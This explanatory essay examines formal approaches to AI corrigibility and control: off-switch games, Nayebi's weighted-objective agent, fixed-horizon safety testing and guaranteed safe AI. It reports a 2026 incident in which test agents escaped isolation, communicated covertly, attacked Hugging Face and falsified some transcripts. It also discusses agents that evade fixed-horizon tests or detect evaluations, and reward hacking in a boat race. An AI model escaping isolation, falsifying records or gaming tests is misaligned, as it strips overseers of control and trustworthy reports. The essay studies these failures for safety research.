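| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

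In this example, the robot asks only if it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to ask. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

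However, the game's guarantee covers only robots whose goal is what is best for their owners and who are as uncertain as they should be. It does not cover a machine that is confidently wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. For example, a robot that is wrongly certain about the papers, and expects its owner to make mistakes sometimes, will throw the papers out without asking.

### Making obedience outweigh everything else

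Nayebi's agent defers to people whatever it believes about their judgement. It adds together five separate scores, using fixed weights. In the one-round version of the model, the agent can act, wait for permission or switch itself off, and it can also message the person. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions, if usefulness ranges from −1 to 1 and the penalty for side effects is either zero or its full amount.

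| Score | Possible values | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for permission | 1 if it waits, −1 if it doesn't | 7 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Telling the truth | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | −1 or 0 | 3 |
| Usefulness | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Waiting leaves the off switch alone, so an agent that waits and does as badly as possible on everything else scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without permission and does as well as possible on everything else scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is always better. In the same way, the other weights make honesty and the avoidance of side effects each outweigh usefulness. Nayebi's first theorem is that every agent that maximises the total meets all the criteria except the fourth, which doesn't arise in a single round.

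This follows almost directly from the weights. It is harder to show that a trained system will behave like an agent that maximises the total. A second theorem allows for two errors, one in the learned scores and one in how well the agent maximises the true total. It limits the chance of a violation to

C × (maximising error + 4 × scoring error),

where C depends on the weights and is about 2.3 in the example. If both errors are 0.001, an agent breaks the rules at most 1.2 per cent of the time.

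Both assumptions are strong. The theorem requires the learned total to be nearly right for every possible history, although the abstract describes the scoring error as an average. Image classifiers that were accurate on average still failed on pictures an adversary had chosen. The theorem also requires the agent's behaviour to come close to the highest possible true total. A system that had learned some other aim might fall short of that, and then the theorem wouldn't cover it.

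For several rounds, Nayebi adds agents that create other agents, which must inherit the same five scores, and a meter that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. The designer decides how much each action raises the meter, so the theorem leaves the meaning of "control" to the designer. The guarantee is also much weaker than in one round:

- Agents in this model value later rewards less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each round of delay. Suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3 at best. Otherwise the designer must also limit the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.3, the limit on violations over ten rounds contains a factor of about 73,000, so the errors would have to be minute.
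- If the agent breaks no rules, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For half the meter and ten rounds, this is 98.8 per cent, which is almost no protection.

Corrigibility also doesn't make an agent beneficial. If a person approves every plan, a perfectly corrigible agent will carry out the harmful ones. Nayebi proved that the two properties are independent. To guarantee a benefit in one round, he assumes a vigilant person who switches the agent off whenever its plan is expected to be worse than shutdown. That person must be able to recognise harm, which was also the difficulty with φ in Villa and colleagues' game.

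### Safe for ever, or for a fixed number of steps

Suppose a hacker replaces the agent's five scores, and an inspector has to check whether the altered agent will ever break the rules. Nayebi proved that no algorithm can determine this for every agent and environment. Consider an agent that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and disables its off switch if it finds one. To know whether this agent will always be safe, the inspector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. An agent could also run any other program and break the rules if that program stops. A method that worked for every agent would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do for all programs.

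Semantic security could cover uncomputable facts because nobody had to compute them, but an inspector has to decide whether an agent is safe. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every agent, so an engineer can still prove that a particular agent is safe if she designs it to be simple enough. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to build only such simple agents, so he limits the time instead. The inspector chooses a horizon H and asks whether the agent can break the rules within H steps.

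Nayebi claims that an efficient randomised test can decide this while protecting a company's private data with differential privacy. The test simulates the agent many times, adds noise to the results, and passes the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter. But he defines a safe agent as one whose chance of a violation is exactly zero. An agent that disables its off switch in one run out of ten isn't safe by this definition, yet it would usually pass. The test can distinguish agents that never break the rules from agents that usually do. A stricter threshold would catch more, but a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million violation would require about three million runs.

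Even a perfect test would cover only a small class of contexts, the first H steps in an environment that somebody has described to a computer. Canetti's definition covers every efficient environment. It also limits running time, but it allows any polynomial, so an adversary can't defeat it by waiting a little longer. An agent that counts to H and then disables its off switch will pass a fixed-horizon test. It may not need to count, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models can tell whether they are in a test.

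A fixed horizon is more useful for jobs that end. If the operator erases the agent after H steps and starts again, the guarantee covers the agent's entire run, as long as the real environment matches the simulated one and nothing carries over from one run to the next.

Others have limited the system's surroundings instead of the time. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) proved that a safety layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes" and warned that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

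### What could a person do that the system cannot?

A definition that covers every efficient algorithm covers every AI system that anyone can run, including those nobody has built yet. But limiting the adversary's computing power only helps if the honest party can do something the adversary can't, such as decrypt a message with a secret key. An AI system is both the assistant and the possible adversary, much as the person reading a database can also be its adversary, so anything that limits the system's ability to do harm may also limit its ability to help.

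The person in charge could instead hold a signing key. If her bank refused any payment she hadn't digitally signed, a system that couldn't forge signatures couldn't pay anyone without her. But this protects only the actions for which someone checks a signature. She must also understand what she is signing. If the system asks her to approve 10,000 lines of code, her signature proves that she approved them but doesn't show that they are harmless.

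To judge an action's consequences, a person would need a method that a more capable system couldn't manipulate. We know of no mathematical problem whose difficulty would provide such a method. Interactive proofs and debate might help, but only where there is an exact statement to prove or a reliable judge.

### The interface that OpenAI intended and the one its agents had

Each of these models lists what the agent can do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot has three options, and Nayebi's agent chooses from actions the designer has listed. An agent that can write and run programs may find actions that aren't on the list.

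OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal tests of how well the company's models could attack computer systems, the models got past controls designed to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In many earlier training runs, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents obtained both.

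Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. They therefore changed both what they could do and what their supervisors could observe.

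OpenAI's technical report says that staff found signs of a break-in on 5 July, removed the agents' access and blocked the routes they had used. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to reach the internet and contact one another. As with ciphers, blocking the known attacks did not ensure protection against new ones.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for the public, so the incident is not evidence of how often released products would behave this way. METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data, described those agents as often unreliable, and did not check OpenAI's report. But both organisations agree that the isolation failed, so a proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to the agents OpenAI was running.

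Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on which of the three definitions is used. By Carlsmith's definition the agents had gone rogue, because they left their operating environment without anyone intending it, but they came nowhere near dominating the planet. For several days OpenAI couldn't reliably direct them, which arguably fits the EU's wording. It could still stop them once it noticed, on 19 July, so the incident doesn't seem to meet the 2026 report's definition.

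Cryptographers could add error messages and running times to their definitions, but the interface of an agent with tools includes every program it can reach, along with each program's undiscovered flaws. A definition could assume that the agent can exploit any possible flaw, but then few connected computers would meet it.

### Whether "adversary" is the right word

One argument for treating an AI system as an adversary is that training and planning search for whatever scores best, and so tend to find any false assumption in the rules. OpenAI gives the example of a program that was supposed to win a boat race. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, and learned to circle and hit the same ones repeatedly instead of finishing. Its designers had assumed that a boat that collected points would also complete the race, and the program exploited that mistake as an adversary would,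 though it had no hostile aim.

Others object that this language misdescribes what AI systems are doing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the July attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI described the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. Some agents hesitated. One noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and another waited for permission, though from a fellow agent. Many already had the right answer but continued because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so the additional attacks did not improve their scores.

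The objection is weak as a criticism of the mathematics, because an adversary in cryptography need not have a hostile aim. A definition that covers every program can be applied without establishing what the agents wanted, which is useful here because the two investigations emphasised different motives. OpenAI named the search for solutions as a main motive, while METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

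The objection is stronger as advice about where to look for remedies. Unlike a cryptographer, who can't change an eavesdropper's aims, a developer can change how an AI system learns and what it is asked to do. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for admitting that they are stuck, might therefore be an easy way to prevent many such attacks. Developers would never arrive at these remedies from a definition that assumes the worst possible program. The remedies would not replace isolation, however, because the developers had not realised that some tasks were impossible, and they may not recognise the next cause in advance either.

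### Replacing the interface with a model of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

Suppose a program controls the traffic lights at a junction. The world model describes how the lamps respond to commands and how long cars take to clear the junction. The specification is that the two roads never have a green light within three seconds of each other. A proof would cover everything the program might do, whatever its aims. People could also use proofs to check a system more capable than they are, because a short, trusted program can check a proof that is very hard to find.

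The proof applies to real traffic only if the world model is accurate. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that people can't describe or measure the physical world in enough detail to prove much about the most serious threats from AI. Supporters answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can include uncertainty and make cautious assumptions, such as allowing for cars slower than any on the road. This is a good reply for a junction, where engineers can measure the cars, but it is less convincing for a general assistant. The assistant's world model would have to predict how people respond to its advice, and its specification would have to define which responses are harmful.

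The approach is still mainly a research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for one version of it, with Dalrymple as its first director. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes alignment in general as an open scientific problem. If a model had treated OpenAI's test computers as isolated from the internet, a verifier could have accepted a valid proof that the agents would never reach Hugging Face. A more cautious model would have had to allow for flaws in the software around the agents, including those its developers had not yet found.
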